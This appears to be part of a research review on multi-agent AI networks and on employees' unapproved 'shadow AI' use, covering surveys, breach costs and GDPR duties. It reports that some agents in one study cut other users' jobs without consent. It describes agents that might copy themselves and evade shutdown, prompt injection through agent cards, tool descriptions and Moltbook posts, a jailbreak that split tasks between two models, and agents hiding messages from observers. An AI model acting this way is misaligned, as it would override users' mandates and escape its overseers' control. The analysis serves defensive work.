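Even if every agent stays within its cap, the chain as a whole can reveal much more, because later agents reuse and transform earlier agents' output.

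Agents combining what they know seems to be a smaller problem when nobody is trying to exploit it. Ogundoyin and Ikram compared what the agents in 172,949 pairs had seen and found no confirmed case in which a pair could reconstruct a protected value that neither agent already had. But Patil and colleagues deliberately split secrets into pieces in their scenarios, and Ogundoyin and Ikram did not. A company whose departments each hold part of a customer's history may be closer to Patil and colleagues' scenarios.

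### What it costs to share less

Data minimisation at a hand-off means that each agent passes on only what the next one needs. El Yagoubi and colleagues built a filter that removed everything else from messages and shared memory. In 120 scenarios, it cut internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4% but also reduced the share of tasks completed from 78.6% to 73.9%. This drop came mostly from tasks in which the agents had a good reason to share data.

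In 50 other scenarios, a stricter rule barred agents from sharing any sensitive data, and task completion fell much further, to between 35% and 65%. At the clinic, the first rule would let the scheduling agent send a name and a time. The stricter rule could block even the name, so the second agent would not know whose appointment to confirm.

Even the 4.7-point figure may be too favourable for a real company. The filter used a list of the fields each task needed, which experts had already written for the benchmark. The clinic could write such a list for routine bookings, but would find it harder for an unusual request.

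A field may also be appropriate to share with one agent but not with another. Ogundoyin and Ikram therefore built a filter that checks who will receive each value. Without a filter, 96.7% of the values that needed protection were exposed. Their filter reduced this to 29.3% and preserved 94.1% of permitted disclosures. Removing every sensitive value the filter could detect reduced exposure by about the same amount, but preserved only 20.5% of permitted disclosures. Most of the remaining leaks were values the filter failed to detect, especially facts stated in ordinary prose.

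The 94.1% figure is less certain than it looks. It is based on only 303 permitted disclosures across ten scenarios, and it does not measure whether the agents finished their tasks. The paper also reports that 0% of permitted disclosures were preserved with no filter, although a system that removes nothing should preserve all of them.

When a system checks the data also affects how well agents complete their tasks. *GapLeak* (2026) tested web agents with six models and found that instructions to use only necessary data reduced disclosure only partly and lowered task success. A check at the moment the agent submitted data removed most unauthorised disclosure without lowering success further. Such a check limits what leaves the network, but it does not reduce excess sharing between agents inside it.

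For predictable work, a company can protect data with little loss of accuracy by limiting messages between agents to fixed fields, such as an invoice number and a payment date. But an agent handling a complaint about a damaged delivery may need the whole correspondence to understand what went wrong. Reducing it to a few fields protects the customer's data but risks giving the customer a wrong answer.

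## Agent networks with no single owner

A clinic that runs both its scheduling agent and the agent that confirms appointments can read their messages, change what they share and switch either off. It loses some of these powers when another organisation owns the second agent. Reid and colleagues sort networks into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment and accept common rules, which they may negotiate themselves or take from a platform such as a marketplace. In open environments, agents interact with no authority above them.

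| Tier | Who can see what an agent does | Who can change it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | The one organisation, for every agent | The organisation | The organisation |
| Federated governance | Its owner, and others if the rules require shared records | Its owner, within the rules | Its owner, or a platform that suspends it |
| Open environments | Its owner | Its owner | Its owner; others can only refuse to deal with it |

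Even an agent with a single owner can be hard to stop. If it has started helpers, they may keep running after the owner shuts it down, unless the software passes the shutdown on to them.

Reid and colleagues write that an organisation enters a tier by choosing to deploy there. But their warning about customers' agents implies that a clinic can also enter another tier without choosing to, as soon as one patient sends an agent to its booking page.

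### One leak in three tiers

The study examines four practices at each tier. Attribution means establishing which agent caused an outcome and who answers for that agent. Authorisation means ensuring that each agent acts on a mandate from the person or organisation it serves. Oversight means that people can follow what agents do and intervene. Evaluation means checking that the whole system is fit for its purpose, before and during use. The clinic's leak, in which the scheduling agent sends a patient's whole medical record to an agent that needs only a name and a time, can serve as a test case for all four.

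In the first case, the clinic owns both agents. Attribution fails if they share one account, because the log shows that the record moved but not which agent sent it or for whom. Authorisation fails if the scheduling agent hands over whatever the other agent requests without checking that somebody has approved it. Oversight fails if staff have so many messages to approve that they stop reading them. Evaluation fails if the clinic tests each agent alone, because the leak occurs only in the message between them.

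The clinic can correct all of this itself. It can give each running agent its own identity, linked to a named member of staff, and check permissions every time an agent discloses information. It can also test the agents together and put known bad messages into the approval queue to see whether reviewers catch them.

Now suppose that a booking company owns the second agent and both organisations have joined a booking platform. The clinic's log ends when the message leaves, and the booking company's log begins when it arrives. Without a common way to identify agents and match the entries, the organisations may be unable to agree on what happened. Reid and colleagues suggest that each organisation sign its own part of the record. A signature commits the organisation to that version of events, though it doesn't prove that the entries are true.

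Authorisation becomes harder because the clinic can't take the record back or control what the booking company does with it. The two agents may also interpret the same word differently. The clinic might mark a field "authorised" because the patient agreed to the appointment, while the booking company reads it as permission to keep the data. Permissions can also go out of date. In an example from the study, a buyer cuts a purchasing agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation lasting several days. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Similarly, if an agent checks a patient's consent on Monday and the patient withdraws it on Tuesday, the agent could still act on that consent on Wednesday.

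The clinic's oversight now covers only its own side. If twenty clinics each send the booking company slightly too much data, only someone who can see all twenty will notice the pattern. Testing is also harder because the clinic can't copy the booking company's agent into its own test system. It must either get the company to join a test or build a stand-in based on guesses about how the real agent works.

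In an open environment, an unknown agent might visit the clinic's booking page, claim to act for the patient and ask about the last appointment. The clinic may not know that the visitor is an agent, and has no reliable way to check whether the patient authorised it. If the clinic discloses the record, it may have nobody to hold responsible, and the same agent can return under another name. Testing helps less here, because tests can confirm that an agent has an ability but can't rule out one that its owner wants to hide.

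Reid and colleagues advise organisations to treat every unknown agent as potentially hostile. One option is for an organisation to severely restrict its own agent. If the clinic's public booking agent could see free appointments but no medical records, no visitor could obtain a record from it. However, it also couldn't answer a patient's legitimate question about a past appointment.

The study also considers more distant dangers in open environments, such as agents that copy themselves and evade shutdown, or that communicate in ways people can't read. It presents these as possibilities to prepare for, not as forecasts.

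### What identity and protocols provide

The other option is to check the visitor's agent identity, a credential that links an agent to the person or organisation responsible for it. Reid and colleagues consider the technical standards for such credentials mature, but no widely trusted body issues them. They compare this with websites, where Let's Encrypt, a free automated service, made security certificates almost universal. Commercial platforms can identify their own agents, but an agent that someone runs on a home computer may have no credential.

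Cancelling a credential is also difficult because, without a central service, an issuer has no reliable way to tell everyone that the credential is no longer valid. Current systems therefore make credentials expire quickly, which works poorly for long-running agents.

An agent's identity is easier to establish when an intermediary already connects the parties. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets cardholders authorise an agent to make purchases. The shop and the banks can see that an agent, not the cardholder, made the transaction. A clinic contacted by an unknown agent through its website has no such intermediary.

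A valid credential can show who is responsible for an agent, but not whether planted text has hijacked it or whether the patient agreed to a particular disclosure. One party may also register many agents that vouch for each other (a Sybil attack). To prevent this, the system must link every agent to a verified person or organisation, so that others can discount repeated recommendations from the same source.

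Identity systems can also help dishonest agents. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* notes that agents could use these systems' cryptographic keys to hide messages in ordinary-looking text. Withholding the keys would not remove the danger, because a newer method can hide messages without them.

Protocols standardise how agents connect. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), from Anthropic, covers connections between AI systems and outside tools. Agent2Agent (A2A), from Google and industry partners, aims to let agents from different vendors communicate in a standard way. Each A2A agent has a "card" that describes it. Other agents use the card to find the agent and as a basis for authentication. With A2A, the timber merchant's agent could send the furniture maker's assistant a structured request about invoice 2217 instead of an email.

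A2A includes mechanisms for secure communication but largely leaves developers to implement them correctly. Software usually trusts agent cards, so an attacker can plant text in one to hijack an agent that reads it. MCP tool descriptions carry the same risk. With either protocol, a malicious service can imitate the name of a trusted one, or a service can change after an agent connects to it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* lists these weaknesses but doesn't estimate how often attackers use them. A common message format also doesn't determine what the booking company may do with a patient's record after it arrives.

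### The Moltbook exposure

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, shows what can happen when a platform has no reliable identities. According to SecurityWeek, it followed the launch of OpenClaw, the framework for personal agents. In early 2026, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change all the data on the platform. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the exposed data included 1.5 million API tokens, 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents. An API token is a secret code that a program uses to log in, so anyone with an agent's token could pose as that agent. Neowin's *Moltbook had an exposed database with over 20,000 emails* adds that some of the 4,060 private conversations contained OpenAI keys in plain text.

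The cause was an ordinary database fault. Moltbook's website sent every visitor's browser a key to the database. Neowin explains that such a key is normally harmless because the database checks which rows each visitor may read or change, but Moltbook had not set up that check. The same mistake would have exposed a social network for people. Wiz reported the fault to Moltbook's team, which secured the database within hours with Wiz's help, according to TechRadar's *AI agent social media network Moltbook is a security disaster*. An initial fix had left existing posts open to editing.

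Someone who edits posts on Moltbook could do more harm than on a site for people. Besides spreading lies or bad links, they could plant instructions for agents that might have access to their owners' mail and files. According to Tenable's *I pretended to be an AI agent on Moltbook*, an agent that reads strangers' posts risks indirect prompt injection even if the database is secure, and the leaked keys also allowed impersonation and direct prompt injection.

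Reid and colleagues cite a risk assessment that found 506 injection attempts on Moltbook in 72 hours, including 60 duplicate posts from one source. The count does not show how many agents followed the injected instructions. The OpenAI keys in private messages are a clearer case of excess sharing. Someone had put these secrets into conversations between agents, and the database fault then exposed them to everyone.

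It is unclear whether that someone was an agent. Gal Nagli of Wiz, quoted by Fortune (2026), wrote that the platform had no way to distinguish an AI from "just a human with a script". Wiz counted about 17,000 people behind the 1.5 million agents, or 88 agents per person. Reid and colleagues treat this as some evidence of fabricated identities, although one person may have honest reasons to run several agents. Because people could easily pose as agents, Moltbook is poor evidence of how agents behave towards each other.

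### Research and guidance

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, a project led by Christian Schroeder de Witt that first appeared in 2025, proposes a research field for agent networks with no single owner. Its central claim is that agents that are safe individually can form an unsafe system. It cites an experiment in which an attacker divided tasks between Claude 3 Opus, a capable model that refused harmful requests, and a weaker Llama 2 model whose safety training had been bypassed. The attacker obtained vulnerable code 43% of the time, compared with less than 3% from either model alone. The result supports the claim, but both models are old, and because the attacker planned the division, the experiment doesn't show that agents would combine in this way unprompted.

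The project takes an "anticipatory posture", studying threats that networks make possible before those threats become common. Its agenda covers the design of shared environments, the origin of data, protocols, monitoring, containment and attribution. It warns that agents may be able to hide messages so well that no observer could detect them. It therefore recommends limits on permissions, resources and shared data that would contain the harm even if nobody noticed the messages. Peters-Gill and colleagues' extended version of CaMeL imposes limits of this kind, but its labels protect data only while every agent in the chain preserves them, which no one can require of a stranger's agent.

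A common proposal for stopping hidden messages between agents is to reword everything they send each other. Reid and colleagues include it among their suggested controls. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports a test in which a team of agents that wrote simple computer games succeeded fully in 15 of 50 attempts. With simple rewording of their messages, they succeeded in 4, and with rewording that took account of context, in 3. Some hidden channels still survived. The test was small, but it suggests that the harm rewording does to agents' work can outweigh its security benefit.

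Existing guidance covers networks of agents poorly, according to Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*. They compared 16 security frameworks, including those from NIST and OWASP, against 193 threats in nine categories. They scored each framework on a three-point scale and expected an average of at least 2, but data leakage averaged 1.340. Only non-determinism, which means the same system can behave differently from one run to the next, scored lower, at 1.231.

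OWASP's guidance for agents ranked first, with 65.3% coverage, but Nguyen and colleagues state that no framework covered a majority of any category. These claims can't both be true of the same measure, because a framework that covers less than half of every category must cover less than half overall. The 65.3% may be an average score of 1.96 divided by the maximum of 3. If the lowest score is 1, a framework that ignored every threat would still get 33%.

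Another weakness is the list of threats, because generative AI drafted about 1,700 candidates and one certified professional did the first review. A framework could therefore score badly for leaving out threats that are unlikely or that it describes in other terms. The comparison is reasonable evidence that guidance on leaks between agents is thin, but the exact scores deserve little weight. They also measure only what the documents cover, so they don't show how often data leaks.

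### When each person has a separate agent

Networks with several owners can also fail without an attacker or a leak. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares a single agent that serves every user with teams in which each user has a separate agent. It covers 77 scenarios in which users compete for a limited resource, with up to five models tested in each setting. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 when the separate agents could message each other.

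| Shared resource | What the figure measures | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Time before a software release | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar, with facts spread over several calls | Urgent patients booked in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84.6% | 70.2% |

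In a fourth setting, agents arranged group orders and bookings. The single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did. Users' agents nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but the request was in that agent's context window in only 47% to 67% of cases when the agent committed to the order. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases for Opus 5, blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages. With the block, 73.1% succeeded, compared with 45.5% when rerun without it.

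The computing budget also produced a problem of authorisation. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. The tools permitted this, but the other users had not. (A Claude model judged whether there was consent, and the researchers did not check its judgements against people's.)

Paliskara and colleagues measured coordination but not privacy. Their best arrangement, a single agent for everyone, creates a privacy risk because the agent reads every user's request in one context window. Reid and colleagues cite an earlier study in which models leaked private information in about 40% of summaries of meetings with several participants, despite explicit instructions to protect it. Competing companies would have good reason not to share such an agent.

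Separate agents can do as well as a single agent. In the clinic, better instructions raised Opus 5's success rate with separate agents across all scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. The researchers could give those instructions to every agent, but under federated governance the members would have to agree on them, and in an open environment nobody could impose them.

### Whether the concern is premature

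Sceptics can point out that the firms Reid and colleagues consulted rarely connected agents on purpose. Those that offered agents to the public usually gave them narrow tasks and strict procedures. Even agents that deal with other businesses mostly deal with people. Pactum's agents negotiate with Walmart's human suppliers, and HappyRobot's arrange freight for companies such as DHL, mostly with human carriers. Much of the evidence about collusion and similar failures comes from simulations. Moltbook's largest exposure came from a database setting, which suggests that a company with a small security team should check its databases first.

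However, a company doesn't control whether its customers use agents. Reid and colleagues report that consumer agents are starting to use companies' services. Companies can't reliably keep them out, because an agent can use the page designed for people without identifying itself as an agent, and capable agents increasingly pass the tests meant to block them. The study includes no count of these visits, so it is evidence that they happen but not that they are common. Even a single agent could cause harm by obtaining the wrong patient's record.

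Reid and colleagues also argue that shared identity systems and monitoring cost less to build while these networks are still forming. That is plausible, but it applies mainly to governments and standards bodies, because one clinic can't build a shared identity system alone. The clinic can reasonably postpone joint tests and shared logs until it has a partner to connect to. It has less reason to delay ending its public booking agent's access to medical records, since that also protects patients from anyone who calls or writes under a false name.

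## What counts as shadow AI and how common it is

Shadow AI is the use of AI tools for work without the employer's approval. If the clerk at the furniture maker pastes a supplier's price list into an unapproved free chatbot to compare it with last year's, that is shadow AI, even if the clerk does so openly. Some unapproved tools are agents that can act in work systems, but the main surveys cover AI tools in general.

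### Shadow IT, carelessness and theft

Shadow IT is the older, broader term for hardware or software that employees use without formal approval from the IT department. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes shadow AI as the fastest-growing form of shadow IT so far. Employees usually adopt both to get their work done. But an unapproved file-sharing service mainly stores what an employee puts into it, while an AI tool also produces text that ends up in the company's work, and its provider may want to train future models on what the employee typed.

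Careless use of an approved tool is a different problem from shadow AI. Suppose the furniture maker had approved a chatbot for drafting letters and told staff not to put price lists into it. A clerk who entered one anyway would break a data rule, but the company would have a contract with the provider and probably some way to find and delete the text. If the clerk used a personal account instead, the company might have neither.

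Theft differs from shadow AI in its purpose. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual study by the American telecoms company, classes the use of unauthorised AI services as a non-malicious action by insiders. A manager who copies the customer list to start a rival firm is stealing it. The two can look alike from outside. Among breaches in which insiders misused their access, Verizon found that convenience was a motive in 60% and money in 33%. A typical convenience case was an employee who emailed company files to a personal account to work from home. A salesperson who used a private chatbot account to carry customer records to a new employer would be engaged in both shadow AI and theft, because using a tool without the employer's approval is shadow AI whatever the employee intends.

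### Where approval is unclear

Suppose the furniture maker pays for the business version of a chatbot, and the clerk uses the same chatbot through a personal account. This is shadow AI even though the company approved the product, because the company's contract does not cover the personal account. This kind of use seems to be common. In a survey by BlackFog (2026), a company that sells software against data theft, 34% of respondents admitted using free versions of company-approved AI tools.

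A supplier can also add AI to software the company already has. After an update, the clerk's accounting program might offer to summarise invoices. Thomson Reuters notes that shadow AI often occurs inside approved platforms, and *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on critical infrastructure, also includes AI features embedded in business software. If the company's review of the program covered features that send invoices to an AI model, the new feature is already approved. If nobody at the company has considered this, the use is unapproved, but the clerk has done nothing wrong. Employee surveys will miss most such cases because few people would think to ask whether a new feature needs approval.

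Managers sometimes let staff use public chatbots that company policy forbids. This is still shadow AI if the manager has no power to change the policy. If the manager does have that power and knowingly allows the chatbot, the company has in effect approved it and the written policy is out of date. In BlackFog's survey, 21% of respondents believed their employer would "turn a blind eye" to unapproved tools as long as the work was finished on time. Senior staff may be the least inclined to object, as 69% of respondents at president or C-level thought speed mattered more than privacy or security, compared with 37% in administrative roles.

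The definition works least well for a firm with no AI policy. Nobody there has approved anything, so every use of AI counts as shadow AI, including a harmless request to shorten a press release. Such use is unapproved but violates no AI policy, so it seems odd to put it in the same category as breaking a ban. Other duties, such as a promise of confidentiality to a supplier, still apply. In BlackFog's survey, 63% of employees thought it acceptable to use AI tools without IT oversight if the company offered no approved option.

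### What happens to text typed into a consumer service

When the clerk pastes in the price list, the text goes to the provider's computers. Encryption protects it on the way, but the provider's software must read it to answer. Four things can then happen to the text.

The provider can store the price list. A chatbot that lets users reopen old conversations has to keep them, and copies may remain in backups for a time after a user deletes one. The furniture maker can't delete the conversation because the account belongs to the clerk, who would still have access to the price list after leaving the company.

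The provider can use the text to train later models, which sometimes reproduce rare passages from their training data. The chance that one price list will reappear in a stranger's chat is small, but removing the list from a model after training is nearly impossible. Some consumer services let users opt out of this use, but an employer cannot check the setting on an account it does not control.

The provider's staff or contractors can read it, for example when they investigate abuse or rate answers. Finally, a court or the police can order the provider to hand over what it has stored. The provider may notify the account holder, but it may not know that the furniture maker is affected.

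Text entered into an AI tool may reach more than one company. Canale and Soulis describe aggregators, which resell access to many providers' models, and relays, which pass requests on under another name. A small app that tidies up spreadsheets may send a price list through one of these to another company's model, and each company involved may have its own terms. Browser extensions can also collect text that the user didn't type. Verizon found that at the average company, more than 15% of users had unauthorised AI extensions in their browsers. It notes that such extensions often collect what the user is viewing, which can include internal pages.

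A business contract can set how long the provider keeps text, whether it trains on it, who may read it and whom it tells about a legal demand. It can also put the accounts under the employer's control. The product version and the provider's exact promises therefore matter more than the brand. *Shadow AI triples in a year*, an article by Nasstar, an IT firm that recommends Microsoft's Copilot, states that companies with Microsoft 365 can use Copilot Chat without their conversations being used for training. That assurance does not cover storage, staff review or legal demands.

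The risk also depends on what people submit. BlackFog reports that 33% of employees had shared research or data sets with unapproved tools, 27% had shared employee data such as names or pay, and 23% had shared financial statements or sales data. In Verizon's data, source code was the most common type of content sent to outside AI models.

### What the surveys counted

Published estimates of unapproved use run from about a fifth of workers to more than three quarters. Many of the companies that sponsored these estimates sell a remedy. *BlackFog launches ADX Vision to combat rising shadow AI risks* (IT Brief UK, 2025) reports that BlackFog cited its own survey when it launched a product for controlling shadow AI in December 2025. Microsoft, which sells "enterprise-grade" AI, concludes in *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations* that only such AI will do. WalkMe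 sells software that guides employees through workplace tools, and its parent company, SAP (2025), published its results. Lenovo, the computer maker, paid for a survey covered in Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training*.

The main academic figure comes from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne with the consultancy KPMG. Jobs and Skills Australia, a government agency, gives two figures, but they come from private surveys by Deloitte Access Economics and Fusion Digital Agency.

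The announcements from BlackFog, Microsoft and WalkMe do not include their survey questions, so the table gives the published description of each answer.

| Sponsor | Sample and date | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| WalkMe | 1,000 US adults who use AI at work, July 2025 | Using AI tools their employer had not approved | 78% |
| Microsoft and LinkedIn | 31,000 people, 2024; the share is of those who use AI | Bringing their own AI tools to work | 78% |
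| Microsoft | 2,003 UK employees, October 2025 | Having used unapproved consumer AI tools at work | 71% |
| Microsoft | The same employees | Doing so every week | 51% |
| BlackFog | 2,000 UK and US employees at companies with more than 500 staff, November 2025 | Using AI tools their employer had not sanctioned | 49% |
| University of Melbourne and KPMG | Workers in 47 countries, November 2024 to January 2025 | Using AI in ways that break their employer's policies | 44% |
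| Lenovo | 6,000 full-time employees of large organisations, 2026 | Using AI outside the IT department's influence and governance | A fifth to a third |
| Deloitte Access Economics | Australian employees, 2024 | Using generative AI secretly at work | About 27% |
| Fusion Digital Agency | Australian white-collar workers, 2024 | Using generative AI without their managers' knowledge | 21% |

Microsoft's figure is 20 percentage points lower when it counts only the respondents who use unapproved AI tools weekly, rather than all those who have ever used one. Workplace Insight's *Most people now use unapproved AI tools despite security and privacy risks* describes the higher figure, 71%, as people who have "used or tried" such a tool, so trying one once may be enough to count.

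The surveys also sampled different groups. WalkMe surveyed only people who already used AI at work, so its 78% is not a share of all employees, although its headline reads that way. The 2024 survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn found that 75% of knowledge workers used AI at work and that 78% of those users brought their own tools, which is a little under 59% of all knowledge workers.

The choice of population explains only part of the gap between WalkMe's and BlackFog's figures. In BlackFog's survey, 86% of respondents used AI for work at least weekly. Counting only AI users would raise the share using unsanctioned tools from 49% to at most 57%, still 21 points below WalkMe's 78%. The rest of the gap must come from other differences, such as the countries surveyed, company size and question wording.

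WalkMe's wording varies. SAP describes the tools as "not approved" by the employer, while WalkMe's announcement (2025) says "not provided". An employer can approve a tool without providing it, for instance by letting staff use their own subscriptions. The phrase "bringing their own AI tools" is ambiguous in the same way. Salesforce, which sells AI agents to businesses, combines the two, reporting that 56% of Australian workers who use AI at work use tools their employer did not provide or approve.

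Secrecy and rule-breaking are also distinct from unapproved use. Employees may use an unapproved chatbot openly, or hide their use of an approved one because they fear looking lazy, a reason Jobs and Skills Australia cites from a Slack survey. The 44% in the Melbourne study are people who broke a policy. That would include someone who put forbidden data into an approved tool, but not someone whose employer has no policy.

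Respondents may also misreport their use of shadow AI because they don't know the rules. According to Fortune (2026), a later WalkMe survey found that 34% of workers did not know which AI tools their employer had approved. These workers may over-report or under-report their use of unapproved tools. (The same survey found that 78% of executives wanted to discipline staff for shadow AI, which is separate from the earlier 78% figures.) Embarrassment probably lowers the figures, since Canale and Soulis report that 61% of employees in the Melbourne study had avoided revealing their use of AI.

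A reasonable estimate is that about half of staff at larger British and American employers used unapproved AI tools in late 2025. BlackFog's figure of 49% and Microsoft's figure of 51% for weekly use are both close to this, but both sponsors profit from a high figure, and Lenovo's range is much lower. Probably fewer staff conceal their use from employers. In Australia, around a quarter did in 2024, and IT Brief Australia later reported a survey by the software company Employment Hero that found one in three did.

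None of these percentages measures harm. *49% of Employees Use AI Tools Their Employer Has Not Sanctioned*, a web page that checks such statistics, notes that "shadow AI" covers both a marketer who runs an unapproved transcription tool on a public webinar and an engineer who pastes live customer data into a chatbot.

### What Verizon's 45% measures

Verizon's 2026 report found that the share of employees who regularly use AI on company devices, "authorized or not", rose from 15% to 45% in a year. It counts anyone who accesses an AI platform at least once every 15 days as a regular user. Many articles cite these figures as the growth of shadow AI, but the figures also include employees who use only their company's official chatbot.

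Verizon helped spread the mistake in its press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026). The summary at the top says that employee use of unapproved "shadow AI" tripled to 45%, but the text further down correctly describes the figure as frequent use of AI tools. Nasstar made the same error in its headline but gave the figure correctly in its first sentence. The claim also appeared on the statistics page, but the page's publisher has since withdrawn it and explained why.

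The report has better evidence on unapproved use. It found that 67% of users accessed AI services from company devices through non-corporate accounts, down from 72% a year earlier. The number of people doing this almost certainly rose, however, because many more employees now use AI. If the two percentages apply to regular users, the share of all employees who regularly used AI through non-corporate accounts nearly tripled, from about 11% (72% of the 15% who were regular users) to about 30% (67% of 45%), though from a much lower base than the headlines imply.

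This estimate is rough. Personal accounts are not shadow AI if the company allows them, and Verizon's figures for company devices exclude chatbot use on employees' own phones.

Verizon also used records from data loss prevention software, which detects sensitive data leaving a company. Shadow AI was the third most common non-malicious insider action the software detected in 2025, and its share of such actions was four times the previous year's. Because these records are of behaviour, they avoid the problems of self-reporting. But they count events rather than people, and they depend on what each company has set its software to detect.

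### IBM's $670,000

The best-known estimate of what shadow AI costs comes from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, which studied 600 organisations that had suffered a data breach. Those with high levels of shadow AI paid on average $670,000 more per breach than those with little or none. The report attributes higher breach costs to employees' hidden use of AI tools and to weak governance.

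People often confuse the $670,000 figure, which is the difference between two groups of organisations, with the same study's comparison between shadow AI breaches and the average breach. VentureBeat (2025) reports that breaches involving shadow AI cost an average of $4.63 million, against $4.44 million for all breaches. It calls this nearly 16% more, but the difference is $190,000, or about 4%.

Neither difference shows that shadow AI caused the extra cost, because the groups may differ in other ways. Suppose that shadow AI has no effect on cost at all, and that what matters is how well a firm keeps track of its data. A breach costs disorganised firms $5.34 million on average and well-organised firms $4.00 million. Disorganised firms are also worse at noticing which AI tools their staff use, so they make up 75% of the group with high shadow AI and 25% of the other group. The average costs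 are then:

High shadow AI: 0.75 × 5.34 + 0.25 × 4.00 = $5.005 million

Low shadow AI: 0.25 × 5.34 + 0.75 × 4.00 = $4.335 million

In this example, the gap is exactly $670,000, but banning every chatbot would save nothing. The figures are invented, but a firm's size, industry or amount of customer data could have a similar effect.

The causation could also run the other way. A serious breach leads to a longer investigation, in which investigators are likely to find more unapproved tools.

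Shadow AI may still cause some of the extra cost. IBM's *What data leaders need to know* reports that 65% of breaches involving shadow AI exposed customers' personal data, compared with 53% of breaches overall. Shadow AI would be part of the reason these breaches cost more if staff had pasted that data into chatbots, but not if the figure is higher only because firms with a lot of customer data use more AI of every kind. IBM's averages don't show which explanation is right. They also don't show whether shadow AI makes a breach more likely, because every organisation in the study had already had one.

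A fairer test would compare firms of the same size and industry that hold similar data. An even better test would be for a large company to give an approved AI tool to randomly chosen offices first, then measure how much sensitive data each office sent to unapproved services before the other offices got the tool.

IBM's next edition, published in July 2026, covers 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, and IBM (2026) puts the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million. The press release does not mention shadow AI, but Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports from the study that the share of security incidents involving it more than doubled to 43%. The average cost of those breaches also rose, though the article does not give the amount. Since the average for all breaches rose by 12%, this does not mean that the extra cost associated with shadow AI has grown.

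The 43% figure is also easy to misread, because "involving" shadow AI doesn't mean "caused by" it. As more employees use AI, investigators will find unapproved tools at more of the companies they examine, including those where the attacker got in another way, such as through an unpatched server.

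## The legal exposure that unapproved AI use creates

Most of the law that governs shadow AI is older than chatbots. It covers how an organisation handles personal data, secrets and records, whatever software its staff use. Sharing one file with an unapproved AI tool can breach several legal duties or none, depending on what the file contains and what kind of organisation holds it.

Suppose the furniture maker is based in France and also sells to households in Britain. A clerk pastes a file of 800 customers into a personal account with an American chatbot and asks which deliveries are late. The file contains names, addresses, orders and delivery notes, and a few notes, such as "wheelchair user, ground floor only", mention a customer's health. The company has not approved any AI tool for this work.

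### European and British data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies in the EU, and Britain has its own, very similar version. Most duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Here the controller is the furniture maker. A company that handles data only on a controller's behalf is a processor.

Article 6 requires every use of personal data to have a lawful basis, such as carrying out a contract with the customer. The furniture maker has a basis for tracking deliveries, and sorting the file serves that purpose whichever program does it. But if the terms of the clerk's account allow the provider to train models on the file, the company has disclosed its customers' data for a purpose it never assessed, probably without a lawful basis. The health notes also need one of the further conditions in Article 9, such as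 explicit consent. The disclosure would be much easier to justify if the provider could use the file only as the company instructed. The company would not need a lawful basis for the disclosure if the clerk had first removed everything that could identify a customer.

Article 28 requires a contract with every processor. The contract must limit the processor to the controller's documented instructions and cover confidentiality, security, deletion and subcontractors. Unless a business agreement covers the account, the company has no such contract, because the terms of a personal account bind only the clerk and the provider. This is the clearest breach in the example. If the provider uses the file for its own ends, the company could argue that the provider is a controller and that no processor contract is needed. The company would then need a lawful basis for giving the file to another controller,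 and it probably lacks one.

Article 32 requires security measures that suit the risk, including steps to make staff handle personal data only as instructed. In a 2023 case about data that hackers had stolen from Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that an unauthorised disclosure is not enough to show that security was inadequate. It also held that the controller must prove its measures were appropriate. The furniture maker would struggle to prove this if any employee could export the whole customer file and nobody had told staff what they could put into a chatbot. It would have a good case if it had trained the clerk, restricted exports and blocked the best-known consumer services.

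The GDPR also restricts transfers of personal data outside the EU. In 2023 the European Commission approved transfers to American companies certified under the Data Privacy Framework, and Britain joined through an extension. Transfers to other American companies usually rely on standard clauses that both sides sign. Whether the clerk broke this rule therefore depends largely on whether the provider is certified, which the clerk is unlikely to have checked. If the account is with the provider's Irish subsidiary, the file first goes to that company within the EU, and the subsidiary is responsible for sending it on to the United States.

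Article 33 gives a controller 72 hours after it becomes aware of a personal data breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the controller must also tell the people affected. The Dutch data protection authority took the view in August 2024 that an employee who enters personal data into a chatbot against the employer's rules causes a data breach. If the employer's policy allows such use, the authority does not consider it a breach, but says it is often still unlawful. In the example, the company would find it hard to argue that the health notes pose no risk. It might not have to report a file of business addresses that the provider had promptly deleted, but it would still have to record the incident.

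The deadline may change, because in November 2025 the Commission proposed extending it to 96 hours and requiring notice only of high-risk breaches. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes as covering the GDPR, cookies, data sharing and AI. The part on AI that became law in July 2026 does not change the GDPR's rules on breaches.

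### American rules on health and financial data

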